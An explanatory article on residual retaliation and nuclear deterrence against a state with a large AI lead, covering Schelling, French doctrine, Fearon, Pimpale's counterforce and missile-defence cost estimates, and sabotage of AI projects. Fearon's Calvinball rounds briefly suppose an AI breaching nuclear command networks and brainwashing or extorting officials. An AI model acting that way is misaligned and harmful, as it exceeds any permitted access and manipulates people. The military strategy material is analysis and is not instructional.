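# Residual Retaliation by Weaker States Against an AI-Dominant Power

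## What residual retaliation is and when it deters

Residual retaliation is the harm that a state could still inflict on a far stronger opponent after that opponent has neutralised its main forces. A large enough lead in artificial intelligence might let one state find and destroy most of a rival's nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers, and shoot down much of what the rival launched. The rival would then look for another way to threaten its opponent, either with a weapon the opponent could not find or with a form of damage that missile defences cannot stop. Strategists disagree about whether these means of retaliation would survive, and about how much protection they would give if they did.

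The dominant power is the state whose lead in AI gives it large military, industrial and intelligence superiority over all others. A weaker state is any state well behind it in AI, whether or not it has nuclear weapons. No state holds a lead of that size today, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the capabilities that would produce one speculative. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority great enough for one state to get its way on all important matters and keep doing so. Patell and Guest point out that such an advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation below what the leading state would find unacceptable. A government that still fears losing a city or two to retaliation if it presses too hard therefore does not have a decisive strategic advantage, however good its AI.

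In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the same distinction from the dominant state's perspective. They use "subnuclear dominance" for a lead that lets a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence still holds, and "strategic monopoly" for one that overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at its mercy. If residual threats work, they might limit a would-be monopolist to subnuclear dominance.

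Deterrence means discouraging an act before it happens. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a well-defended border does. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to make whoever commits the act suffer for it. A weaker state whose army, air force and missiles cannot stop the dominant power has lost most of its capacity for denial and has to rely on punishment. Nuclear states have usually based punishment on a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. The attack they prepare to survive is a counterforce strike, which is meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before it can use them.

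In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways an attacker could remove a state's ability to launch a second strike. The attacker could destroy the whole arsenal, cut the communications leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect all three to be difficult even with AI, largely because the attacker would have to deal with every submarine, truck-mounted launcher and silo at about the same time. Winter-Levy also argued that even perfect missile defence would leave a determined state some options.

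A weaker state's options for retaliation have little in common except that they are hard to intercept. Winter-Levy mentioned uncrewed undersea vehicles, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon, and small nuclear devices that a state might smuggle into its opponent's territory or leave there before a conflict. Other options include biological weapons, attacks on undersea cables, satellites and power grids, and a long insurgency against occupying troops. A nuclear device already near its target could do enormous damage at once, but a single informer might expose it. An insurgency needs no secret arsenal, though it can hurt the dominant power only if that power occupies territory.

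### The power to hurt

Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation of why a state that has lost, or is certain to lose, can still have leverage in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He distinguished brute force, which takes or holds something regardless of what the enemy wants, from the power to hurt, which works through what the enemy wants and fears. A stronger army can cancel a weaker one, but suffering does not cancel in this way: "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." His examples include Palestine in the late 1940s, where Jewish militants could not expel the British but could cause enough fear and frustration to eventually influence a decision.

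For most of history, the power to hurt an enemy nation came only with victory. The victors could enslave or massacre the losers, who could do nothing comparable in return because the victors' army stood between them and the victors' homes. In the First World War, the Allies could not inflict decisive suffering on Germany until they had beaten its army. In the Second, Germany's V-2 rocket could hurt Britain directly, but its payload was too small to be decisive. In Schelling's account, nuclear weapons changed this because a state could now do "monstrous violence to the enemy without first achieving victory".

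Schelling cautioned that a successful surprise attack may remove the victim's means of reply if its weapons or the vehicles that carry them are vulnerable. He compared this to two gunfighters in a Western town, who can each kill the other, though only the slower one dies. The whole dispute over AI is about whether this caveat applies. A weaker side can hurt a stronger one without first defeating it only as long as it can reach its target. If a dominant power could find every weapon, or stop each one on its way, the weaker side would again have to win before it could hurt its enemy.

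Schelling also noticed that carrying out such a threat achieves nothing by itself. The United States threatened to destroy Soviet society if the Soviet Union attacked, yet a hundred million Soviet deaths would not have stopped an attack already under way. A state benefits from the threat while holding it in reserve. Once the threat has failed to deter an attack, the state has much less reason to carry it out, and an opponent can see that in advance.

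### The French argument for a small force

French strategists built a national doctrine, *dissuasion du faible au fort* (deterrence of the strong by the weak), on the claim that a small nuclear force can restrain a much larger state. Colonel Pierre Gallois put the idea to Charles de Gaulle in May 1956, when de Gaulle was out of power, according to Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024). Tsiporah Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, a 2026 Hudson Institute report, traces how the idea became policy. De Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for France once the Soviet Union could strike them. In November 1959, before France had tested a bomb, he announced a force meant to threaten an aggressor's population and economic centres.

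The French nuclear force only had to threaten enough damage to make conquering France not worthwhile, so it did not need to match the Soviet one. De Gaulle said in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake", and Theatrum Belli's *La sanctuarisation du territoire national par l'atome* explains that the aggressor risks more than the prize is worth. France might be a great prize, but perhaps not worth losing several large Soviet cities. Gallois spoke of the "equalising power of the atom". He held that a nuclear arsenal was credible simply because it existed, since the destruction it threatened was so great, and that the number of weapons mattered little.

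That last step was the weak one, and the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked it in 1959 in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine. He named Gallois among those who thought the nuclear stalemate was automatic. He argued that owning weapons and the means to deliver them did not guarantee deterrence, because the requirements for it were stringent. French practice came to reflect the same concern. As Fried notes, France has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since the 1970s, relying on concealment to guarantee its second strike, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in the French warhead stockpile since 1992. The French argument is sound about the value of a surviving weapon, but it doesn't help determine whether one will survive an opponent with vastly better intelligence.

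### The deterrence inequality

Survival, willingness, damage and prize fit into one line. A threat of retaliation deters an attack if

s × w × D > G

Here s is the chance that some means of retaliation survives the attack, w is the chance that the weaker state uses it if it survives, D is the damage the retaliation would do, and G is the attacker's gain minus its other losses from the attack. D and G have to be in the same unit.

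Suppose the dominant power assigns a gain of 100 units to overthrowing a rival government and a loss of 5,000 to the destruction of one of its own large cities. It believes that its first strike has a 90% chance of eliminating everything the rival could retaliate with, so s is 0.1. It also believes there is a 50% chance that the survivors would use whatever is left, so w is 0.5. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 250, which is two and a half times the gain. The attack is therefore not worthwhile, even though the chance of retaliation is only 5%.

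Better surveillance can reverse the result. With w, D and G unchanged, the break-even value of s is 100 ÷ (0.5 × 5,000), or 0.04. The threat therefore stops deterring once the dominant power thinks it has more than a 96% chance of eliminating every weapon. A weaker state can try to raise s by hiding more weapons, but this helps far less if finding one leads to the rest.

Deterrence also depends on the size of the demand, and a weapon that would deter conquest may do little to deter lesser pressure. Suppose the dominant power wants only a trade concession worth 10 units. It launches no first strike, so the hidden weapon is intact and s is close to 1. But a government that might destroy a city to avenge its own overthrow is very unlikely to do so over tariffs, given what would follow. If w is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 5, which is less than the concession is worth, so the dominant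 power goes ahead with the demand.

Nuclear politics already works somewhat like this. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on a balance of nerves, and that the risk of escalation is greatest over issues such as territory and regime survival. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries can still do little to make it give way on what it cares about most.

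The simple inequality leaves out one of Schelling's conditions. For a threat to coerce, the victim must believe that good behaviour will spare it. If the dominant power sees some chance u that the weapon will go off even if it holds back, through malice, panic or accident, then holding back has an expected cost of u × D. The test becomes

(s × w × D) − (u × D) > G

In the example of the overthrown government, a u of 3% makes restraint 150 units worse for the dominant power, which eliminates the margin for deterrence. A hidden weapon that looks unsafe can therefore give that power a reason to attack.

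Multiplying probability by damage is also a crude picture of how leaders decide. It treats a 5% chance of losing a city as equal to the certain loss of a twentieth of one, and few presidents would see it that way. 80,000 Hours highlighted a long-running dispute about how much damage matters. Many academic strategists hold that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the devastation would make "winning" the exchange meaningless. Advocates of damage limitation, an approach long reflected in US government policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. The dispute matters more for residual retaliation than for large arsenals, because a remnant may be able to threaten only two cities. Winter-Levy regards the level of unacceptable damage as a political question that technology cannot settle, which seems right. This means that analysts cannot determine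 D from a list of weapons.

### What the attacker believes

The dominant power's leaders decide whether to attack using their own estimates of every term in the inequality. Suppose the true value of s is 0.3 but they believe it is 0.01. They then calculate an expected loss of 25 in the example against a gain of 100, so they attack and face a 15% chance of losing a city. Deterrence fails even though the weaker state's weapons are good enough. Conversely, a state with nothing hidden may be safe for years if its opponent suspects otherwise.

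Doubt about whether a first strike would succeed generally favours the weaker state. Lalwani asked the 80,000 Hours audience to imagine telling a president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and asked whether the president would believe it enough to launch hundreds of warheads. Nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real target. Lalwani also cited Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, who has argued that AI could improve military deception and so offset some of its gains in surveillance. Leaders may also choose not to use an advantage they have, as the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons.

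However, secrecy can also hurt the weaker state. Rivals can see a missile defence system being built and respond to it, but they may not notice if the dominant power gets much better at analysing intelligence it already collects, a possibility Winter-Levy raised. A weaker state could then keep relying on a deterrent that its opponent no longer feared. To make its threat credible again, it would have to convince the opponent that it has a weapon it cannot safely show and is ready to use it.

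### Sabotage before dominance

A weaker state might prefer to stop a rival before it becomes dominant. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because such projects are easier to sabotage than to protect.

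MAIM and residual retaliation both borrow the language of nuclear deterrence, but they are separate ideas. MAIM aims to stop the lead from forming, and it works mainly by denial, meaning that a would-be monopolist should expect its project to fail. It also operates while rivals can still rely on their ordinary forces. Residual retaliation assumes that sabotage failed or was never tried, and that those forces are now of little use. The two overlap at the top of the escalation ladder, where a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a vulnerability that exists alongside mutual nuclear destruction rather than replacing it.

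A government's expectations about residual retaliation should also affect how it behaves before a rival becomes dominant. Patell and Guest warn that adversaries who feared an American decisive strategic advantage might attack preventively, even at some risk of nuclear war and even if no such advantage were technically possible. A weaker state that trusts its hidden weapons can wait to see how large the lead becomes, but one that expects to lose them has a stronger motive to strike the data centres while it still can.

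## The case that weaker states could still punish

The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state has good reason to trust its weapons to survive a rival's AI lead, provided it bases them carefully. His chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", appears in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. Fearon uses the term for everything from present-day systems to a hypothetical superintelligence, because he wants his argument to hold across that range. He claims that a state can hardly ever escape the danger of losing its major cities, because its opponents will respond to any attempt by trying to restore the danger, and they have many ways to do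 so even without advanced AI.

Fearon's main example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's and about 7% of that of the United States, and before 1945 a country in its position would have needed a powerful ally to survive against a determined great power. Its nuclear weapons now make invasion very dangerous, so long as some of them would survive a first strike. Fearon compares older conflicts to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. So even enormous AI-driven economic growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

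The argument applies only to states that already have nuclear weapons or can get them. A weaker state without them would need another way to threaten the dominant power's cities.

### Arguing against an unlimited AI

Fearon complains that much of the debate resembles Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If people can assume that AI has any power the laws of physics allow, they can always invent a threat that no policy could meet. The only rational response would then be to immediately destroy all AI research worldwide. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib share the complaint. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), they call underrating AI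 the most common mistake in these discussions, and assuming a godlike AI the second most common.

Fearon illustrates the game with four rounds. In the first, an AI breaks into the networks that a country's leaders use to control their nuclear forces. He replies that the country should rigorously air-gap those systems, or disconnect them from outside networks. In the second, the AI gets past the air gap by brainwashing or extorting the people who run the system, or even the country's leaders. Fearon says he is not sure what anyone could do about that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

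In the third round, missile defence is perfect. Fearon doubts that physics and engineering permit this, but his main reply is that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its opponent's territory in advance. In the fourth, AI detects every smuggling attempt, and Fearon replies only that this "would really be something."

He concedes more in his second reply than he suggests. A dominant power could benefit from manipulating people without anything like mind control, because intelligence services have always recruited individual insiders. One well-placed officer in a weapons programme might reveal where many of the weapons are. AI that made such recruitment somewhat easier would threaten a hidden arsenal long before it became a danger to civilisation.

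The joke in the fourth round stands in for an argument Fearon makes later in the chapter. He says that only highly effective and near-universal mind control could guarantee that a defender had stopped every smuggled device or undersea drone, or even let the defender work out its chance of success. Most of the case for residual retaliation depends on this claim that the dominant power could never be sure it had found every weapon, however many an AI might find.

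### Why a first strike is hard to trust

Some limits on prediction apply to any intelligence. Fearon imagines a general who chooses among several lines of attack by tossing coins in a private room. An AI can't foresee the choice before the order goes out, because it can't get the information it would need. Complicated events are similarly hard to predict, because doing so would take too much information about interactions that nobody can observe. For the same reason, Fearon doesn't expect AI to predict next week's winning lottery number.

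A disarming strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles and people to all do what the plan required. Suppose the plan had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working. The chance that all of them worked would be only 37%. Real planners add spares and send several weapons against each target, so one failed step need not ruin the plan, and the true odds might be much better than that. But Fearon argues that nobody could find out the true odds in advance. Air traffic control is also very complicated, but its operators run it every day, whereas a first strike happens once. Planners would have no real cases to check a simulation against, so they would struggle to tell a better forecast from a misleading one.

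Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach much the same conclusion by examining each weapon in turn. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that seawater blocks radar almost completely and that only low-frequency sound travels far through it, picking up distortion and noise on the way. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Better tracking would not help against the deepest command bunkers, which are about 700 metres underground and might survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

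Winter-Levy sees cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear force, and also the hardest to assess. The attacker can't test its malware on the real command network, since the attempt might look like the start of a war. It has to test on a model of the network, which can only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of one of the best-protected systems in the world. Fearon adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side recovered.

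Neither side can rehearse fully, since the weaker state can't practise retaliating after losing its capital either. This is a bigger problem for the attacker, which needs almost everything to work, while the retaliator may need only one weapon to arrive. The dominant power could also test part of its plan in peacetime by tracking a rival's submarines for years and checking its estimates whenever one returned to port. A long run of correct estimates would reasonably increase its confidence that it could find the submarines, but it would learn much less about whether it could destroy them all within the same hour.

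Coates, in a forthcoming paper that Patell and Guest cite, also concludes that technical conditions make a decisive strategic advantage unlikely, even for a state that alone had powerful AI. Such an advantage has to last, so one successful strike would not be enough if a rival could later rebuild its arsenal.

### Deception and cheap countermeasures

A state that hides its weapons can also mislead whoever is searching for them. Edward Geist develops this point in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Herbert Lin reviewed in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). Many strategists expect AI to give commanders an almost perfect picture of the battlefield. Geist argues that it could also work as a "fog-of-war machine" and so allow nuclear deterrence to hold, according to Perry World House's summary in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.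 Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes these machines as whole systems of deception that combine AI-generated fakes with false radio and radar signals.

Decoys can defeat even a very good sensor. Suppose a country has 100 real missile launchers and 2,000 decoys, and the attacker's AI recognises 99% of the real launchers and mistakes 5% of the decoys for real ones. It will flag 99 launchers and 100 decoys, so about half of its targets will be fake and one real launcher will go undetected. An attacker short of missiles can require stronger evidence before flagging a target, but it will then miss more of the real launchers.

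Better AI could undo much of this. If the error rates fell tenfold, to 0.1% for launchers and 0.5% for decoys, the attacker would waste weapons on only ten decoys and would have a 90% chance of identifying every launcher. Who wins therefore depends on whether deception improves as fast as detection.

Geist argues on theoretical grounds that detection can't completely overcome concealment. As Fearon reports the argument, a first strike depends on sensor fusion (combining readings from many different sensors into one picture), and results in theoretical computer science suggest that no computer could solve the version of this problem that a disarming strike requires. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't sure he would go that far, and his caution seems right, because intractability proofs usually concern exact answers in the hardest cases, and an attacker may be satisfied with a good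 approximation in the case it faces. An approximation would still leave some risk of missing a weapon.

The practical argument about cost is stronger. Lalwani and Winter-Levy list several ways to protect mobile launchers that need no advanced technology, such as covering roads with netting, building decoy vehicles or simply driving faster. Winter-Levy also cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who worked through the likely moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Fearon credits Andrew Lim with the suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into large inland lakes, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are old technology and are not connected to a network, so hackers can't reach them directly.

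The dominant power could use deception too, by disguising its preparations for an attack or feeding false data to a rival's early-warning system. Abbey's page for *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* quotes Simon Ings of *New Scientist*, who read Geist as predicting a world that favours "those who seek to confound" rather than either side. A weaker state also has to know what its opponent's sensors can detect, or its decoys may fool only the sensors it knows about. Its best protection might be to hide weapons in several unrelated ways, so that no single advance in detection exposes them all.

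### What a 95% success leaves

Even a first strike that destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would not change the political stakes, according to a summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), because the surviving 5% could still do vast harm to the United States. If the arsenal had 600 warheads, 30 would survive.

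An attacker that destroys 95% of warheads on average could face very different risks. It might reliably destroy 570 of the 600 warheads, which would almost certainly leave some retaliation possible. Or it might have a 95% chance of destroying all of them and a 5% chance of destroying none. Real arsenals fall somewhere in between because warheads survive or are destroyed in groups. Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

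The number of separate hiding places therefore matters more than the number of warheads. If a state has 50 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has less than an 8% chance of destroying them all. In the earlier example of an attack to overthrow a government, the threat stopped deterring once the chance that anything survived fell below 4%. To reach that threshold against 50 independent launchers, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.92% against each. The strength of this case depends on the launchers' fates being independent. A common-mode failure, such as one broken code that reveals every location, would invalidate the calculation. Any surviving warheads would also have to get past missile defences, which cope much better with a few missiles than with hundreds.

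The argument also assumes that the attacker can't tolerate even a small retaliation. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani for 80,000 Hours, was not convinced. She said that an attack with five weapons would be extremely different from one with 300, so a country that could reliably destroy 295 of them might face a different decision. Later in the interview, while discussing very fast AI progress, Winter-Levy said that states know what nuclear war looks like but can only guess how bad it would be if another state won the AI race. That gives them a reason to avoid the danger they know, which is a plausible claim about most leaders in peacetime.

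In peacetime, the attacker compares being hit by 30 warheads in retaliation with being hit by none. In a crisis, if it fears that its opponent is about to launch, it compares 30 with 600. Let q be the chance that the opponent will strike first if the attacker waits. If damage is proportional to the number of warheads, attacking looks better once q × 600 exceeds 30, or when q is above 5%. If the first 30 warheads would do 80% as much harm as all 600, q has to be above 80%. A leader who sees a large difference between a small retaliation and a full one will therefore be tempted to strike at a much lower q. Fearon expects the main danger to come from this sort of mutual fear. He thinks a deliberate attack out of the blue is unlikely, because few political goals would seem worth the risk.

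### Time to adapt and a government to retaliate

All these countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy describes a race between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If they adapt too slowly, those states are vulnerable until they catch up. He gives a Cold War example from research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them, and for a while the US Navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

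AI could open such windows more often. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which discusses the American deterrent, warns that strategic defence systems generally take a very long time to change and that an adversary with much faster science might outrun those changes. It also questions whether any credible modification could protect present systems against weaknesses that AI might find. These worries are much greater for a poor country with a small arsenal than for the United States. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers, suggests that AI-assisted research could change the nuclear balance by the mid-2030s.

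The dominant power faces delays of its own. Its armed forces would have to test a new capability, rewrite their doctrine and train people to use it, and Winter-Levy expects this to take far longer than the technical breakthrough. Fearon similarly argues that even a brilliant weapon design still needs factories and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. These delays help a weaker state least when the breakthrough is in intelligence analysis, because the weaker state may not notice it. If that state waits for proof, it may start dispersing its weapons too late.

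Retaliation also needs someone to order it. An attack that killed a country's leaders or cut them off might leave its surviving weapons unused, so some nuclear states have prepared for this. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate if the commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if the system detected signs that the national command had been destroyed. Goldstein and Salib expect more states to consider automatic launch, or giving commanders launch authority in advance, if AI seems likely to disarm them. They also imagine a weaker state threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile in place, in the hope that fear of a nuclear winter would deter an attack. No missile defence could stop that, but the threat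 is hard to believe because the state would be endangering its own population and every neutral country along with its enemy.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz (2026) argues more generally that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. The states with the most to fear from a dominant power would therefore have the strongest motive to adopt the most accident-prone systems.

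The earlier inequality shows how much accident risk a weaker state could tolerate. In the example of the overthrown government, the attacker expected to lose 250 units, partly because it saw only a 50% chance that the survivors would retaliate. Automatic launch might raise that chance to nearly 100% and the expected loss to 500. But each percentage point of risk that the system fires without an attack reduces the value of restraint by 50 units. If that risk exceeds 5%, the weaker state has less deterrence than it had without automation, and above 8% the dominant power does better by attacking.

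## The case that a large AI lead would remove the threat

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed case that a state with a large AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival and survive any retaliation. Pimpale also makes this case in a shorter 2026 article for AI Frontiers. He assumes AI that can do most programming and routine office work, around the clock and faster than people, while human engineers direct it. His argument doesn't rely on superintelligence or new physics. He thinks a disarming strike has always been physically possible, but the satellites, sensors and interceptors it requires have cost too much.

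That makes his case harder to dismiss than the ones Fearon compared to Calvinball, because a sceptic can dispute each price. It also has some historical precedent. For a brief period in the 1950s, the United States might have been able to destroy the Soviet nuclear force without serious retaliation. Pimpale also cites a secret 1983 government study which found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos.

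### Reversing the cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In the AI Frontiers article, Pimpale imagines a state that can add a nuclear missile to its arsenal for $1 million. If an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender spends $10 for every $1 its opponent spends, and loses the arms race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only 10 cents for every dollar, and a weaker state that builds more missiles just uses up its own resources faster.

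Past arms races often ended in treaties because both sides found them about equally ruinous. Pimpale expects AI to end that symmetry, since each further round would favour the side with better AI.

Pimpale expects large savings because aerospace companies spend so much on desk work. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28% to 48% of spending, and administration another 21% or 22%. Components are expensive for similar reasons. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing costs, which are spread over very few units. He thinks an American ground-based interceptor, which cost about $70 million in 2011, might eventually cost about $3 million.

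The same accounts show how hard that would be. Production took the remaining 31% to 51% of spending, so even if AI made all research and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To cut them tenfold, AI would also have to eliminate two-thirds to four-fifths of production costs. That is conceivable, because production includes the salaries of test and quality engineers as well as welders. Pimpale also suspects that a company like SpaceX could already build the interceptor for a quarter of the price without AI. AI would then have to cut the price another sixfold.

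The weaker state's costs matter just as much. If AI made its missiles ten times cheaper, each would cost $100,000, the same as the interceptor, and neither side would have the advantage. If they became only three times cheaper, each would cost about $333,000, and the defender would still have the advantage. Pimpale expects Russia, for instance, to depend on open-source models several years behind the best ones. The cost ratio therefore depends on how far apart the two states are in AI, and progress that reached both equally would change it little.

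### A strike in peacetime

Pimpale thinks the easiest attack to carry out would be a surprise one in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, their bombers at airfields and most of their missile submarines in port. The attacker would have to find the few submarines at sea and destroy everything else before the other side's leaders could respond.

Leaders might launch on warning, firing their missiles on evidence of an incoming attack, before it lands. To do so they have to receive the evidence, judge it, decide and send the order, and a delay at any step might stop them. Pimpale thinks they would need at least 15 minutes, while missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10. He regards this as the part of the plan that depends least on AI.

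Satellites and underwater drones would look for the submarines, and for any launchers that had left their garrisons. Pimpale rates the launchers as the easier target, although a country that had prepared thoroughly might still save many of them. Silos are easy to find but hard to destroy. More accurate missiles could destroy them with much smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. He discusses civilian deaths because American leaders in the 1950s recoiled from the expected toll even when they had the advantage, and a less deadly attack would be easier to order.

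Missile defence would then have to stop whatever survived. Fearon and Winter-Levy emphasise that an attacker can never be sure of destroying everything. Pimpale largely agrees, but argues that an attacker that misses 5% of an arsenal can still succeed if it can shoot that 5% down. The better its defences are, the more mistakes it can make earlier on and still succeed.

He estimates that all this would take two to five years once a state had a sufficient AI lead. The missile defences alone would take three to five years, so the two-year figure looks optimistic unless the state starts building them before it has the lead. The United States has already begun work on Golden Dome, a planned defence system that would include interceptors in orbit.

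### Intercepting 30 warheads

Suppose an attack leaves a weaker state with 30 warheads, as in the earlier example of an arsenal of 600. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it spread them evenly over the 30 warheads, about ten warheads would get through.

With four interceptors per warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4.1%. The chance that none of the 30 warheads gets through is then (1 − 0.041)³⁰, or about 28%. Using eight interceptors per warhead raises this to about 95%.

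| Interceptors per warhead | Total | Chance that no warhead gets through | Cost at $70 million each | Cost at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 28% | $8.4 billion | $360 million |
| 8 | 240 | 95% | $16.8 billion | $720 million |
| 9 | 270 | 98% | $18.9 billion | $810 million |

In the earlier example of an attack to overthrow a government, the threat stopped deterring once the chance of a usable weapon fell below 4%. Eight interceptors per warhead leave about a 5% chance that at least one warhead arrives, so the threat still deters. Adding a ninth per warhead would lower that chance to about 2%, which is below the threshold, and would cost the dominant power $90 million at Pimpale's future price. Improving the interceptors would help as much as adding more. If each had an 80% chance of success, four per warhead would leave the same 5% chance that at least one warhead arrives.

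These figures cover only the interceptors. Each interceptor currently sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and AI would do little to make concrete and digging cheaper. Pimpale suggests grouping interceptors in batteries and putting many small kill vehicles, the parts that hit the warhead, on each rocket.

The calculation also assumes that there are no decoys and that each shot succeeds or fails independently. If each warhead travelled with nine decoys that the defender couldn't distinguish from it, firing eight interceptors at every object would take 2,400 interceptors. At $3 million each, they would cost $7.2 billion, which a superpower could afford. Pimpale also proposes using lasers to pick out the real warheads.

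Money helps less if the shots are not independent. A shared software error or an unfamiliar decoy might make every interceptor miss. If there is a 10% chance of such a failure, no number of interceptors can raise the chance of complete success above 90%, and in the example the threat still deters. The dominant power could reduce this risk by building several kinds of defence that fail for different reasons. But it would be relying on these defences to save its cities without ever having been able to test them fully against the real weapons.

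Pimpale's second layer of defence is a fleet of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles soon after launch, before they released their warheads and decoys. He puts the cost at about $20 billion, half for launching the interceptors and half for building them, compared with American defence spending of over $800 billion a year. He assumes that launch prices fall from about $1,600 per kilogram to $100, mainly because of reusable rockets, and that each interceptor costs about $100,000. Planners of a similar American project in the 1980s expected to pay $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. If neither price fell, the fleet would cost about $250 billion to $310 billion.

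Pimpale acknowledges that the orbital fleet is also weak against salvos, because only the interceptors near a launch site at the right moment can reach a missile, and each works once. In his illustration, if stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, stopping ten fired from the same place takes 100,000. Even at his low prices, each extra missile in the salvo would cost the dominant power $2 billion to counter, far more than the missile would cost to build. AI might reverse the cost-exchange ratio for ground-based interceptors facing a small, scattered remnant, but a single fully loaded submarine would still have the advantage over the orbital layer.

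### Superweapons and a lead of months

Hendrycks and colleagues make a more general argument that doesn't depend on any particular weapon. They argue that superintelligence would speed up all future military innovation, and that a state that alone possessed it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. They use "superweapon" to mean an AI-enabled breakthrough that gives one state a decisive advantage. Some superweapons, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, would leave that country's nuclear deterrent intact. Others might overturn deterrence altogether, for example by making the oceans transparent and so exposing submarines, or by stopping every missile. They also include "unknown unknowns", which nobody can yet describe.

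Unknown weapons are the hardest for a weaker state to counter, because it can't prepare for an invention it hasn't imagined the way it can disperse launchers that satellites might find. However, nobody can assign a probability to a threat that nobody can describe, which was Fearon's complaint. The comparison with Cortés is also loose, since he had tens of thousands of indigenous allies and was helped by a smallpox epidemic. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals deter dominance by threatening sabotage, so they don't treat it as inevitable.

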